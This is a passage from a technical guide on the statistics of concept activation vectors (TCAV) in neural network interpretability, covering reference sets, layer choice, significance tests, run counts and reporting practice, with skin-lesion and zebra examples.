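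At the last layer this can be made exact. With $w$ for the weights of the final linear step, the sensitivity for a difference-of-means CAV is

$$w\cdot(\bar x-\bar z)=\text{mean logit of the concept examples}-\text{mean logit of the references}.$$

The TCAV score is 1 whenever the classifier rates the concept pictures as more malignant, on average, than the references. This holds for any feature that is common in melanomas, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Earlier layers and fitted classifiers don't follow the equation exactly, but the same bias can affect them. Matching the two sets for diagnosis would remove the melanoma component. One of the three kinds of concept set in the melanoma audit by Rahman and colleagues comes close, because all its pictures are of benign lesions.

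The CAVs for the confounders seemed more reliable, with high accuracies and responses mostly to the right part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of each CAV belongs to each position in the image. The medical concepts were concentrated in the centre, where the lesion is, and "dark corners" in the corners. But "dark borders" was concentrated at the top, which suggested that the example images were biased in position. Flipping the images at random raised the accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers, though the vector remained lopsided.

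Even then the results stayed inconclusive. The scores suggested some sensitivity to dark corners, but their standard deviations were large. For "ruler", the score was above the null score at layer 3.4 (in the third of the network's four stages) and below it at layer 4.2 (the last block). The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than 1%, so they were no basis for trusting one layer over the other.

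The two scores in the ruler comparison also measure different things. The last block of a ResNet-50 is one of the layers where a run can only score 0 or 1, and Nicolson and colleagues leave it out of their ImageNet experiments. The ruler score at this block is therefore a share of reference sets, while the score at layer 3.4 is a share of lesions. A result below the null score at the last block may mean only that the lesions photographed with a ruler looked less malignant than the references, so the conflict between the two scores is weaker evidence of a change inside the network than it first appears.

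### What published studies report

Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers use CAVs, in medical imaging and in computer vision more widely. They name six papers that could have benefited from checking whether layers agree, and nine that could have benefited from checking for entanglement, on subjects including skin lesions, breast cancer and chess (their summary table lists eight). Almost none of the papers they reviewed had tested whether these properties affected the results, and the few that did had fitted CAVs at several layers. The review doesn't count how many papers did everything right, so it gives examples rather than a rate.

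More recent studies state their choices more fully, though sometimes not fully enough for a reader to know what a vector means.

| Study | References | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | derm7pt lesions without the concept | First layer after the last convolution |
| Rahman and colleagues | "The rest of the same pool" | Middle and last layers |
| *ConEx* | Segments showing other concepts | Several, compared with each other |

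Schwinghammer and colleagues trained 48 skin-lesion classifiers and fitted 20 CAVs per concept for each. Their references are lesions without the concept, but it is unclear from the description whether a lesion with an atypical network can serve as a reference for "typical network". In the pigment-network example, that choice reverses the sign of the sensitivity.

Their main finding is that TCAV results barely change when the tested photographs come from a different hospital's dataset. They reversed the scores where a low value was expected, then averaged over runs and concepts. The medians for different datasets differed by 0.022 on average and 0.054 at most. This tests only the class inputs, since the concept pictures, references and layer stayed the same.

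The choice of layer may have contributed to the result. If only linear steps follow the layer, the score cannot depend on which photographs the researchers test. The small differences show that not all of the classifiers were linear from that layer on, but a nearly linear classifier would give almost the same agreement. Repeating the comparison at an earlier layer would show whether the choice of layer mattered.

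Taken literally, the description by Rahman and colleagues means that their reference images also show the concept. For one kind of concept set, the pool is the derm7pt images in which experts marked the concept as present. They draw 60 images from this pool as the concept set and take the random set from "the rest of the same pool". If so, both sets come from the same population, and any CAV fitted to them would be noise. The same wording covers their other concept sets, where the pool is the tenth of the images with the strongest signs of the concept.

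TCAV succeeded on 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 test classifiers, which would be very unlikely with such references. Either those tests used different sets or the wording is imprecise, and a reader can't tell which. A score near the null score in this audit could therefore mean that the classifier ignores the concept or that the CAV never captured the concept.

Guidance for applied work still concentrates on the concept examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends trying several concept sets at several layers, testing on concept examples from other hospitals and scanners, and including control concepts that should have no effect. The reference examples need the same attention, because if the images of dead tissue come from one scanner and the reference images from another, the CAV for "necrosis" will point partly along the difference between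 scanners at every layer where activations differ between the scanners.

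## What the standard significance test shows

Even two random sets of pictures yield a CAV. To guard against such meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, and run a significance test on the resulting scores. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent across fits.

They use a two-sided t-test. If $s$ runs have mean score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$, the test computes

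$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt s}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected score is 0.5. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a $t$ at least as far from zero as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a threshold, the analyst rejects the null and treats the concept as related to the class. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at $\alpha/2$, or 2.5% for the usual $\alpha$ of 5%. The halving is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

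The test evaluates the mean score, so it doesn't directly check whether the runs agree. If 70 of 100 runs score 1 and 30 score 0, the mean is 0.7 and $t$ is 4.3, which is highly significant. But an analyst who stopped after one run would have a 30% chance of reporting the opposite effect.

### Comparing with 0.5 or with random CAVs

The value 0.5 comes from a symmetry. Suppose an analyst draws two random sets of equal size from the same source and fits a CAV that points from one to the other. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Both orders are equally likely, so the scores average 0.5.

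Inputs with a zero gradient break this symmetry because TCAV never counts them as positive. If they make up 10% of the class, random CAVs have an average score of 0.45, and with enough runs a test against 0.5 would report a negative effect for a concept that has none. Comparing the concept's scores with those of random CAVs avoids this error because the same inputs lower both averages.

Nicolson and colleagues fit random CAVs to pairs of random sets. They then test whether the mean score of these CAVs differs from that of a concept's 30 CAVs, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. Their null score, the mean score of the random CAVs, is often very close to 0.5.

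The official TCAV code also uses random CAVs. Its `plot_results()` function runs an ordinary two-sample t-test separately at each layer. Captum's tutorial uses the same t-test routine but compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for the random set from the same classifiers.

| Version | Runs per concept | Compared with | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Typically 500 | 0.5 | α/2 |
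| *def plot_results()* | Set by the user | Random CAVs | 0.05 |
| Captum | 4 | Opposing scores from the same runs | 0.05 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 30 | Random CAVs | 0.01 |

Captum's comparison amounts to a test against 0.5, but it exaggerates the evidence. When the classifier separates only two sets, the random set's vector is the exact reverse of the concept's, so a score of 0.98 for "striped" comes with 0.02 for "random". The t-test counts the second score as independent data. This multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt2$ and doubles the degrees of freedom, which lowers the value $t$ must exceed. With four independent, normally distributed runs, a concept whose expected score is 0.5 would come out significant at the 5% level about 18% of the time.

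The choice of null can also change whether a result is significant. Suppose 100 concept runs have a mean TCAV score of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while 100 random runs have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Testing the concept runs against the fixed value 0.5 gives a $t$ of 5.0. Testing them against the random runs gives only 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level, because this test includes the uncertainty in the random mean.

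The ordinary t-test in the official code assumes both groups have the same variance. This matters when one group has many more runs than the other. With 10 concept runs averaging 0.62, 100 random runs averaging 0.50, and the same two standard deviations, the ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.21 and Welch's test gives about 0.02.

The PyTorch Concepts documentation page for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* describes the test differently again, as a comparison with CAVs fitted on random labels, and leaves the test itself to a separate example script. If a paper reports only "significant, p < 0.05", readers therefore can't tell which hypothesis was rejected.

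### What a rejection means

A meaningless set of pictures can come out as significant in the test. Suppose an analyst treats 50 random photographs as a concept and contrasts them with new random sets of 50 from the same source, and the 50 photographs happen to contain a little more grass than average. They stay the same in every run, so the CAVs on average point slightly towards grass, and the expected score is almost never exactly 0.5.

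The size of this problem is easy to calculate for the difference-of-means CAV at a layer where every input has the same gradient. Let $U$ be the signed distance along the gradient from the source's mean to the fixed set's mean, measured in standard errors, and let $W$ be the same quantity for a new reference set. A run scores 1 when $W$ is less than $U$. If $W$ is normally distributed, this happens with probability $\Phi(U)$, so the expected score for these 50 photographs is $\Phi(U)$. Across fixed sets, $U$ is also normally distributed, so $\Phi(U)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

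A 5% t-test against 0.5 would therefore give a significant result for about 65% of such meaningless sets with 30 runs and about 91% with 500. Using the average of the random CAVs as the null doesn't help, since that average is also about 0.5. At earlier layers the gradients differ between inputs and the expected scores may be closer to 0.5, but with enough runs the difference from 0.5 will still be significant.

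Captum includes a control of this kind. It treats one random set as the concept, fits it against three others and finds no significant difference. But with three runs, the test can detect only very large or very consistent effects, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen with 500 runs.

Rejecting the null shows that the average score for the chosen concept pictures differs from the null score, given the reference source, layer and fitting method. It doesn't show that the CAV represents the concept. In the melanoma case, many scores for medical concepts agreed across layers even though the CAVs barely detected their concepts or confused opposite ones.

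Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the network ignores the concept. If stripes strongly raise the class logit for half the inputs and strongly lower it for the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5. The test can also miss a large effect when there are too few runs. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' code repository uses only two random experiments, and two runs with scores of 0.80 and 0.90 give a p-value of 0.09 in a test against 0.5.

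### More runs and more tests

For a fixed mean and standard deviation, $t$ grows with the square root of the number of runs. The table shows this for a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.12, assuming independent runs.

| Runs | t | 95% confidence interval for the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.54 to 0.58 |

The result is not significant with 10 runs and highly significant with 100, though the effect is the same size. The additional runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, but at about 0.56 the effect is still weak. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, even a mean of 0.511 would be significant at the 5% level. The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value here because it shows both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

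Studies usually test more than one concept. Testing ten concepts at five layers for four classes requires 200 tests. If no effect exists and the tests have their nominal error rate, about 10 of them will be significant at the 5% level. Correlation between the tests doesn't change this expected number, but it can make the false positives cluster. The same concept may then be significant at several neighbouring layers, which looks like corroboration.

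Kim and colleagues correct for two tests, which would still leave about five false positives among 200 tests. The 1% threshold that Nicolson and colleagues use would leave about two. A full Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 200 and requires a p-value below 0.00025, which keeps the probability of any false positives at 5% or less. The plotting function in the official code applies no correction.

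Kim and colleagues say their Bonferroni correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, but it is stricter than that goal requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to control this rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/200, and counts every result up to that point as significant. It is often more suitable for exploratory work with many concepts because it misses fewer real effects.

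Showing only significant results causes further distortion. Kim and colleagues report only CAVs that passed their test. With 500 runs this hardly biases the displayed scores, but with 10 runs and a standard deviation of 0.12, a positive effect needs a mean score above about 0.586 to pass at the 5% level. If the true mean is 0.56, every published positive score is too high. The official plotting function also hides the size of insignificant effects by drawing a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk in its chart instead of the mean score.

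### Runs that share pictures

The t-test divides by $\sqrt s$ on the assumption that each run adds independent evidence. But when every run uses the same 50 concept pictures, the runs give independent evidence only about those pictures.

In the example with a mean of 0.56, suppose that collecting new concept pictures would shift the mean score with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error for the concept in general is then

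$$\sqrt{0.08^2+\frac{0.12^2}{s}},$$

which is 0.089 for 10 runs and 0.081 for 100. The corresponding values of $t$ are 0.7 and 0.7, so the apparently overwhelming result of 5.0 disappears and more runs hardly help. The figure of 0.08 is only an assumption. In Martin's comparison, changing the training examples mattered much less than changing the reference set, so for some concepts the true value may be small. An analyst who never changes the concept pictures has no way of knowing.

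A small reference pool causes a similar problem. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the multi-run method as splitting the random examples into disjoint subsets, which gives independent runs if the examples are independent draws from the source. In their image experiments, however, they draw sets of up to 300 examples with replacement from a pool of 1,000. Fifty sets of 300 require 15,000 draws, so the same images recur across sets.

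For a difference-of-means CAV, averaging these 50 runs gives a precise estimate of the vector for that pool. But the pool's mean differs from the mean of the source it came from, and the variance due to this difference is 15 times the variance that remains from drawing the 50 sets. This matters to an analyst who wants to generalise to all photographs, although the CAV variance still falls as $1/N$ within a pool. Five hundred disjoint sets of 50 require 25,000 pictures, which is more than most medical collections can supply, though ImageNet has enough.

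Random CAVs can also share data. Ten random sets form 45 pairs, and each set appears in nine of them. If CAVs are computed as differences of means, the CAV from set A to set C is exactly the sum of the CAVs from A to B and from B to C. A t-test that treats the 45 scores as independent therefore underestimates the uncertainty in their mean.

### Scores at 0 and 1

The t-test also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their mean to be roughly normal. When only linear steps follow the layer, each run scores exactly 0 or 1, but the mean of hundreds of independent runs is still close to normal, so the test works reasonably well.

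The t-test doesn't give a correct p-value when four runs all have a TCAV score of 0 or all have a score of 1. The standard deviation is then zero, $t$ is infinite, and the software either reports a p-value of zero or fails. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, all four runs agree 12.5% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.125. A binomial test calculates this probability directly. At least six runs have to agree before the binomial test can reach the 5% level.

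A t-test on means also can't distinguish a concept that scores 0.5 in every run from one that scores 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. Captum draws box plots of the scores next to its p-values, and these plots would show the difference. The second box in its comparison mirrors the first, so a box of random-only scores would be more informative.

### Permutation tests

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* replaces the t-test with a permutation test. The analyst randomly shuffles the concept and reference labels among the pictures, fits a CAV to the shuffled labels, and computes its TCAV score. Repeating this several hundred times shows what scores arise when the labels are unrelated to the pictures' content. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the score from the original labels.

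This test checks whether the concept's score is unusual among individual meaningless scores. The t-test instead compares averages, and its standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows. In a related criticism, the researchers say the t-test underestimates the variance of the null distribution.

They tried both tests on pairs that seemed unrelated, such as textures and the class "great white shark" in GoogLeNet. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result for the shark class before any correction. RCAV is their variant, which takes a finite step along the CAV and measures the change in the class probability.

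| Test | TCAV | RCAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

TCAV with the t-test also gave 100% for colours and the class "apron". Correcting for multiple tests changed neither figure, and it can't fix a test that rejects the null hypothesis almost every time.

These percentages come from few results. They are consistent with three textures tested at five layers, which would make 60% nine results out of 15. The researchers chose the pairs because an effect seemed unlikely, but no one knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the "false positives" may be real effects. The ordering of the tests is still informative, because the network and the class were the same for each.

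A permutation test can also miss real effects. With 50 concept and 50 reference pictures, shuffling rarely splits the concept pictures evenly between the two new groups. The difference between the groups' proportions of concept pictures has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a shuffled CAV typically contains about a tenth of the real concept difference, in either direction. TCAV scores don't depend on the vector's length, so if the class gradients respond strongly to the concept, even this tenth can push a shuffled score close to 0 or 1.

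In a layer followed only by linear steps, the real CAV and every shuffled CAV score exactly 0 or 1. All the scores are therefore equally far from 0.5, so the p-value is 1 however strongly the network uses the concept. Testing the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive signs avoids this, provided the analyst does not normalize the length of the difference-of-means CAV.

The number of permutations limits how small a p-value can be. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* uses 500 and notes that testing more layers requires proportionally more permutations. Its formula can give a p-value of zero, which overstates the evidence. The usual fix is to count the real labelling as one of the permutations, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/501, or about 0.002. Each test would then need at least 3,999 permutations to pass a full Bonferroni correction for 200 tests.

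### Resampling the concept pictures

Shuffling labels doesn't show how much a score depends on the particular concept pictures. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept examples and the reference examples as random, and in their description of the multi-run method, each run can use a separate subset of each. Splitting 50 concept pictures across ten runs would leave five per run, and the CAVs would be very noisy.

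A bootstrap keeps the sets at full size. For each run, the analyst draws 50 pictures with replacement from the 50 concept pictures, draws a new reference set, and refits the CAV. The spread of the resulting scores reflects the sampling of both the concept pictures and the reference set. The analyst should report this spread, for instance as the range of the middle 95% of scores, without dividing it by the square root of the number of runs. More runs measure the spread more accurately but don't add new concept pictures.

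The bootstrap also adds some noise, which can pull the scores towards 0.5. It can't detect a bias common to all 50 pictures, such as every striped picture showing cloth, because every resampled set has the same bias.

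## A procedure for checking a concept-based conclusion

A statistically significant TCAV score can still depend on the analyst's choice of reference pictures and layer. The nine steps below check whether a conclusion depends on either choice. Steps marked "inferred" follow from the experiments and calculations on reference sets and layers rather than from published advice.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
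| 1. Write down the claim as a sign, a ranking or a size | Inferred |
| 2. Fix the layers and reference sources before seeing any scores | Inferred |
| 3. Check CAV accuracy on held-out pictures and the cosine similarity between redrawn CAVs | Nicolson and colleagues require a minimum accuracy; the similarity check is inferred |
| 4. Run a pilot and set the number of runs from its spread | Kim and colleagues recommend repeated runs; the calculation is standard statistics |
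| 5. Enlarge the reference sets and see whether the vector and the score settle | Wenkmann and Garreau recommend large sets for stable vectors; the check on the score is inferred |
| 6. Repeat at early, middle and late layers | Nicolson and colleagues recommend several layers; spacing them out is inferred |
| 7. Repeat with a second, defensible kind of reference set | Inferred |
| 8. Check similarities between related and opposed concepts | Nicolson and colleagues recommend this |
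| 9. Report the whole grid, with intervals | Inferred |

### The claim and the grid

"Stripes raise the zebra output for most zebras" is a claim about a sign and only needs scores above the null score. "Stripes matter more often than dots" is a ranking, so it depends on the difference between two scores. "Stripes raise the output for 70% of zebras" is a claim about size and needs a narrow interval and similar scores across the grid. TCAV counts only signs, so none of these claims describes how strongly stripes affect the output.

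The analyst should also state whether the claim covers only the photographs tested or zebras in general. With 150 photographs and a score of 0.7, the choice of photographs can add a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/150}=0.037$, and more runs don't reduce it.

Three layers and two reference sources give six scores. If the concept has no effect and the six tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 26%. An analyst who picks the layer after seeing the results can therefore easily find an effect where there is none.

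Nicolson and colleagues work mostly with late layers, because early activations may contain more irrelevant information and later ones can represent more complex concepts. But in their skin-lesion classifier, the CAVs for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, so a check without an early layer could miss a simple feature tied to a position in the image. The layers should be well apart, because neighbouring layers, such as the three consecutive blocks in Captum's tutorial, tend to give similar results anyway. Each layer needs at least one nonlinear step after it, or every TCAV score will be 0 or 1.

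A second reference source is defensible if the analyst would accept, before seeing its score, that a contrary result counts against the claim. If the concept images show striped cloth, pictures of plain cloth are a good second source alongside random photographs, because the presence of cloth then doesn't distinguish the concept images from the reference images.

### Checking the vectors

Nicolson and colleagues leave out an early layer of their small network because some concepts were hard to detect there, and they focus on CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy. That threshold is a convention, but it would have ruled out the medical concepts in the skin-cancer case before anyone looked at their TCAV scores. Test accuracy from a single split of the data is too noisy to compare with the threshold. With 50 concept and 50 reference pictures, a third of them held out, an accuracy of 90% has a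 standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the analyst should average over several splits.

Another check is to compare how hard the concept is to learn with how hard the class is. Ramaswamy and colleagues found explanations of the class "bedroom" that relied on concepts harder to learn than "bedroom" itself. If a network recognises the class easily but a classifier can barely detect the concept in the network's activations, the concept is a doubtful explanation.

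For the similarity between redrawn CAVs, Nicolson and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs of CAVs with different reference sets. Thirty CAVs give 435 pairs. In the case of a difference of means, a short calculation shows what to expect. If $L$ is the length of the limiting CAV and $V$ is the CAV variance, two independent redraws have an average dot product of $L^2$ and an average squared length of $L^2+V$. Their cosine similarity is therefore roughly

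$$c\approx\frac{L^2}{L^2+V}.$$

A similarity of 0.5 means the noise is as large as the signal. Since $V$ falls as $1/N$, using four times as many reference pictures should raise the similarity from 0.5 to 0.8, and sixteen times as many should raise it to 0.94.

Low similarity between CAVs makes a single CAV hard to interpret. At a late layer of ResNet-50, for example, individual "striped" CAVs emphasised different parts of the image depending on the reference set, although the average over many CAVs was nearly uniform. Low similarity doesn't by itself invalidate a score, because the noise may lie in directions that hardly affect the class.

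### Setting the number of runs

If the pilot scores have standard deviation $d$ and the analyst wants a standard error of $e$, the number of runs is

$$s=\left(\frac{d}{e}\right)^2,$$

rounded up. With $d=0.15$ and $e=0.02$, this gives $7.5^2=56.25$, so 57 runs. The 95% interval is then about 0.04 either side of the mean.

The recommended number of random experiments varies widely across software examples and instructions. The TCAV package's example call on PyPI uses two, which would give a standard error of 0.11 at this spread. The instructions for a GitHub repository that discovers concepts automatically recommend more than 20, and the example there uses 40, which would give a standard error of 0.024.

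No fixed number suits every model. Wenkmann and Garreau fit curves to the variance of TCAV scores in several settings. At 50 reference examples, those curves imply the following:

| Setting | Standard deviation of the score | Runs for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image textures, logistic regression | 0.05 | 6 |
| BERT, a language model, classifying film reviews, logistic regression | 0.17 | 73 |
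| Income prediction from a table, concept "female", support vector machine | 0.29 | 208 |

These figures are for one layer of each model, and Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating for every new architecture, layer or implementation. In the worst case, half the runs score 0 and half score 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and requires 625 runs.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the spread. If 20 roughly normal scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.22, which means between 33 and 120 runs are needed. The analyst should therefore recompute the standard error after the planned runs and add more runs until it is small enough, rather than stopping because a p-value has fallen below 5%.

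Ranking concepts takes more runs than estimating a single score, because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, each concept needs 113 runs for a standard error of 0.02 on the difference. Using the same reference sets for both concepts can reduce this number. If their scores then have a correlation of 0.5 across runs, 57 runs per concept are enough.

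For a claim about stripes in general, the analyst also needs the spread from a bootstrap of the concept pictures.

### Enlarging the reference sets

The analyst next repeats the runs with twice as many reference pictures per set. The similarity between redrawn CAVs should rise roughly as the formula predicts. The mean score may move away from 0.5, because larger sets reduce the noise in the CAVs that pulls it there. With 57 runs at each size and a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.028. A change of less than about 0.06 is therefore compatible with a mean score that no longer depends on set size. If the change is larger, the analyst should double the set size again.

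If the vector doesn't settle, the fitting method may be the cause. According to the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted for an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the variance of support vector machine CAVs falls only from 0.79 to 0.50 as $N$ rises from 10 to 300, while the variance of difference-of-means CAVs falls from 0.73 to 0.03. Changing the method then does more than raising $N$. Adding concept pictures also helps. In their tests on images, tables, text and image–text models, larger concept sets generally made the CAVs and concept sensitivities more stable, but the TCAV scores responded less predictably.

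Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed supply of pictures, but an analyst who can get more should keep the set size at which the mean stabilized and use the extra pictures for more runs.

### Repeating across the grid

The concept pictures, class photographs and fitting method stay the same in every cell of the grid. Within each source, every layer should also use the same reference sets, so that the analyst can compare layers run by run. The spread can differ between cells, so the analyst needs to estimate it separately for each cell.

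Before looking at the similarities between concepts, the analyst should write down which ones to expect. For example, "striped" and "zigzagged" should be more similar than "striped" and "dotted", and "regular" should not be the closest match for "irregular". Nicolson and colleagues compare only CAVs trained with different reference sets, because sharing a reference set can by itself make two concepts look similar.

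Noise shrinks these similarities towards zero, so related concepts can look unrelated. If redrawn CAVs have a similarity of $c_A$ for one concept and $c_B$ for the other, dividing the observed similarity between the two concepts by $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$ approximately corrects for this. For example, when both redraw similarities are 0.5, an observed similarity of 0.2 between the concepts corresponds to about 0.4 between their limiting CAVs.

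### A worked grid

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst claims that stripes raise the zebra output for most of 150 zebra photographs, at every layer tested. The concept pictures show striped cloth, and the two reference sources are random photographs and plain cloth. The table shows three possible outcomes, with standard errors in brackets. Every cell has 57 runs and a null score of 0.50.

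| Layer | References | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Random | 0.61 (0.02) | 0.51 (0.02) | 0.58 (0.05) |
| Early | Plain cloth | 0.58 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.05) |
| Middle | Random | 0.74 (0.02) | 0.52 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.02) |
| Middle | Plain cloth | 0.69 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.02) | 0.39 (0.02) |
| Late | Random | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.06) |
| Late | Plain cloth | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.06) |

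In outcome A, the sign is robust. Even the lowest score, 0.58, has a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.62. Ordinary 95% intervals are enough because the claim requires all six scores to be above 0.50, so a high score in one cell by chance cannot establish it. Scores from the two sources differ by at most 0.05 at any layer, which is within sampling noise. But the scores range from 0.58 to 0.90, so the grid doesn't support a claim about size, such as "stripes matter for 90% of zebras".

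Outcome A also doesn't quite support a claim about zebras in general. Allowing for the choice of 150 photographs widens the interval for the lowest score to 0.49–0.67, which includes 0.5. With 1,000 photographs, the interval would be 0.53–0.63.

In outcome B, the result holds only at the late layer. The analyst can report that a step towards stripes raises the zebra output there, with either kind of reference. Because the analyst singles out that layer only after seeing the scores, its interval should allow for all six tests. Dividing the 5% significance level by six widens the interval to about 2.7 standard errors on either side. For the lower of the two late-layer scores, this gives 0.71 to 0.81, which is still above 0.50, so the narrower claim holds. Scores near 0.50 at the other layers don't show that the network ignores stripes there.

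Outcome C supports no conclusion about the original claim. At the middle layer, stripes appear to raise the output when the references are random photographs and to lower it when they are plain cloth. Both scores are more than five standard errors from 0.50, so the conflict is not noise. At the other two layers, all four 95% intervals include 0.50.

### What to do when a check fails

Outcome C has wide intervals, so it needs more runs. Reducing a standard error from 0.05 to 0.02 takes 6.25 times as many runs, or 357 instead of 57. If that many runs is impractical, a smoothed score can reduce the noise.

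Schnoor and colleagues tested smoothed scores on bird photographs, with ten labelled attributes as concepts and ten species as classes. They redrew the CAVs 250 times in each setting and compared four methods. The smoothed score designed to match the multi-run average had the lowest variance and gave almost exactly the same concept ranking as the multi-run score. But a smoothed score is not a simple share of photographs, so a claim about that share has to change.

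When layers disagree, the analyst should first rule out simple causes: low CAV accuracy at one layer, a spread of scores too wide to show a difference, or only linear steps after the last layer tested. If the disagreement remains, the claim should name the layer it applies to. Averaging the six scores in outcome B would give 0.60, which doesn't describe any of the layers.

When reference sources give conflicting results, the analyst must decide what to contrast the concept with. In outcome C, a step from random photographs towards striped cloth raises the output, but a step from plain cloth towards striped cloth lowers it. If the question is what stripes add to an otherwise similar surface, plain cloth is the better reference. The analyst can report that result as a new hypothesis, but needs new pictures to test it because they chose the source after seeing the scores.

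More runs or a smoothed score can't settle this kind of disagreement. In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues built the contrast for each attribute in two ways. One compared all birds that had the attribute with all birds that lacked it. The other made this comparison within each species and averaged the differences, which reduced the effect of the species mix. The share of photographs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. As the sample grew, some smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced result, because the noise shrank and the systematic difference remained.

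### What the procedure costs

Testing one concept at three layers, with two reference sources and 57 runs per combination, takes 342 classifier fits. Repeating every run with reference sets twice as large brings the total to 684. If the sets grow from 50 to 100 pictures and no picture appears in two runs, each source needs 5,700 pictures. An analyst with a smaller pool can reuse pictures across runs, but the standard error then applies only to that pool.

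The analyst can compute the gradients for each class photograph once and reuse them for every concept, source and run, because they depend on the photograph and the network but not on the CAV. One backward pass per photograph yields the plain gradients at all three layers, so 150 zebra photographs need 150 passes. Recomputing the gradients for each of the 684 fits would take 102,600 passes. Integrated gradients need more passes, one per step for each photograph, and Captum's tutorial uses five steps.

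Other savings are also safe:

- Store the activations of the concept and reference pictures. One forward pass per picture covers all the layers.
- Reuse each CAV for every class, since the fit doesn't involve the class. Captum's source code has a helper that fits CAVs in parallel and takes a path for saving them.
- With random sets of equal size, calculate the mean null score as half the share of class inputs with a nonzero gradient, instead of fitting random CAVs. (Random CAVs still show how far individual meaningless scores can stray.)
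- Use the difference of means instead of a fitted classifier.

With a difference-of-means CAV, the sensitivity of a zebra photograph is the average dot product of its gradient with the concept activations, minus the average with the reference activations. The analyst can therefore compute every dot product once and average different subsets for each run. In this example, storing the dot products takes about 1.7 million numbers per layer, while storing the activations would take 1.5 billion in a layer with 131,072 activations. The accuracy and similarity checks still need the activations, but 30 CAVs per cell are usually enough for those checks.

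The time to fit each classifier grows roughly in proportion to the size of the reference set. Wenkmann and Garreau report that splitting the same pictures into twice as many runs took about 1.5 times as long, because each fit adds overhead.

Some shortcuts save time but weaken the conclusion. Copying the number of runs from another model ignores differences in spread between the models. Using one layer's score for its neighbours is safe only if the method is the difference of means and the steps between the layers are linear. Dropping the second source after the first gives a clear result removes the check that can detect outcome C.

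### What to report

To repeat the result, other researchers need:

- the claim in its original wording, and when the analyst chose the layers and sources;
- the network and its weights, the exact name of each layer, whether the activations come before or after a ReLU, and which operations follow;
- the number and origin of the concept pictures and class inputs, with the rule for selecting them and, where possible, the files;
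- for each reference source, whether it can contain the concept, the size of the pool, the number of pictures per run, whether pictures recur across runs, and the random seeds;
- the fitting method, including the penalty, the scaling of activations, the optimiser and the stopping rule;
- the class output (logit or probability), the type of gradient and the treatment of zero sensitivities;
- CAV accuracy and redraw similarity for every cell, and the similarities between related concepts;
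- the number of runs and the rule that set it, with the standard deviation as well as the standard error;
- the null score, the significance test, its threshold and the total number of tests;
- every cell of the grid, including the insignificant ones, and preferably the score of each run.

The fitting details can change the size of the noise. On tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that dividing each activation by its largest absolute value produced more variable sensitivities than using raw or standardised activations. A stronger penalty made the CAVs less variable, partly because it shortens them. It also made the TCAV scores less variable, even though they don't depend on the vector's length. Two analysts who both report "logistic regression, 50 random images" could therefore need quite different numbers of runs for the same precision.
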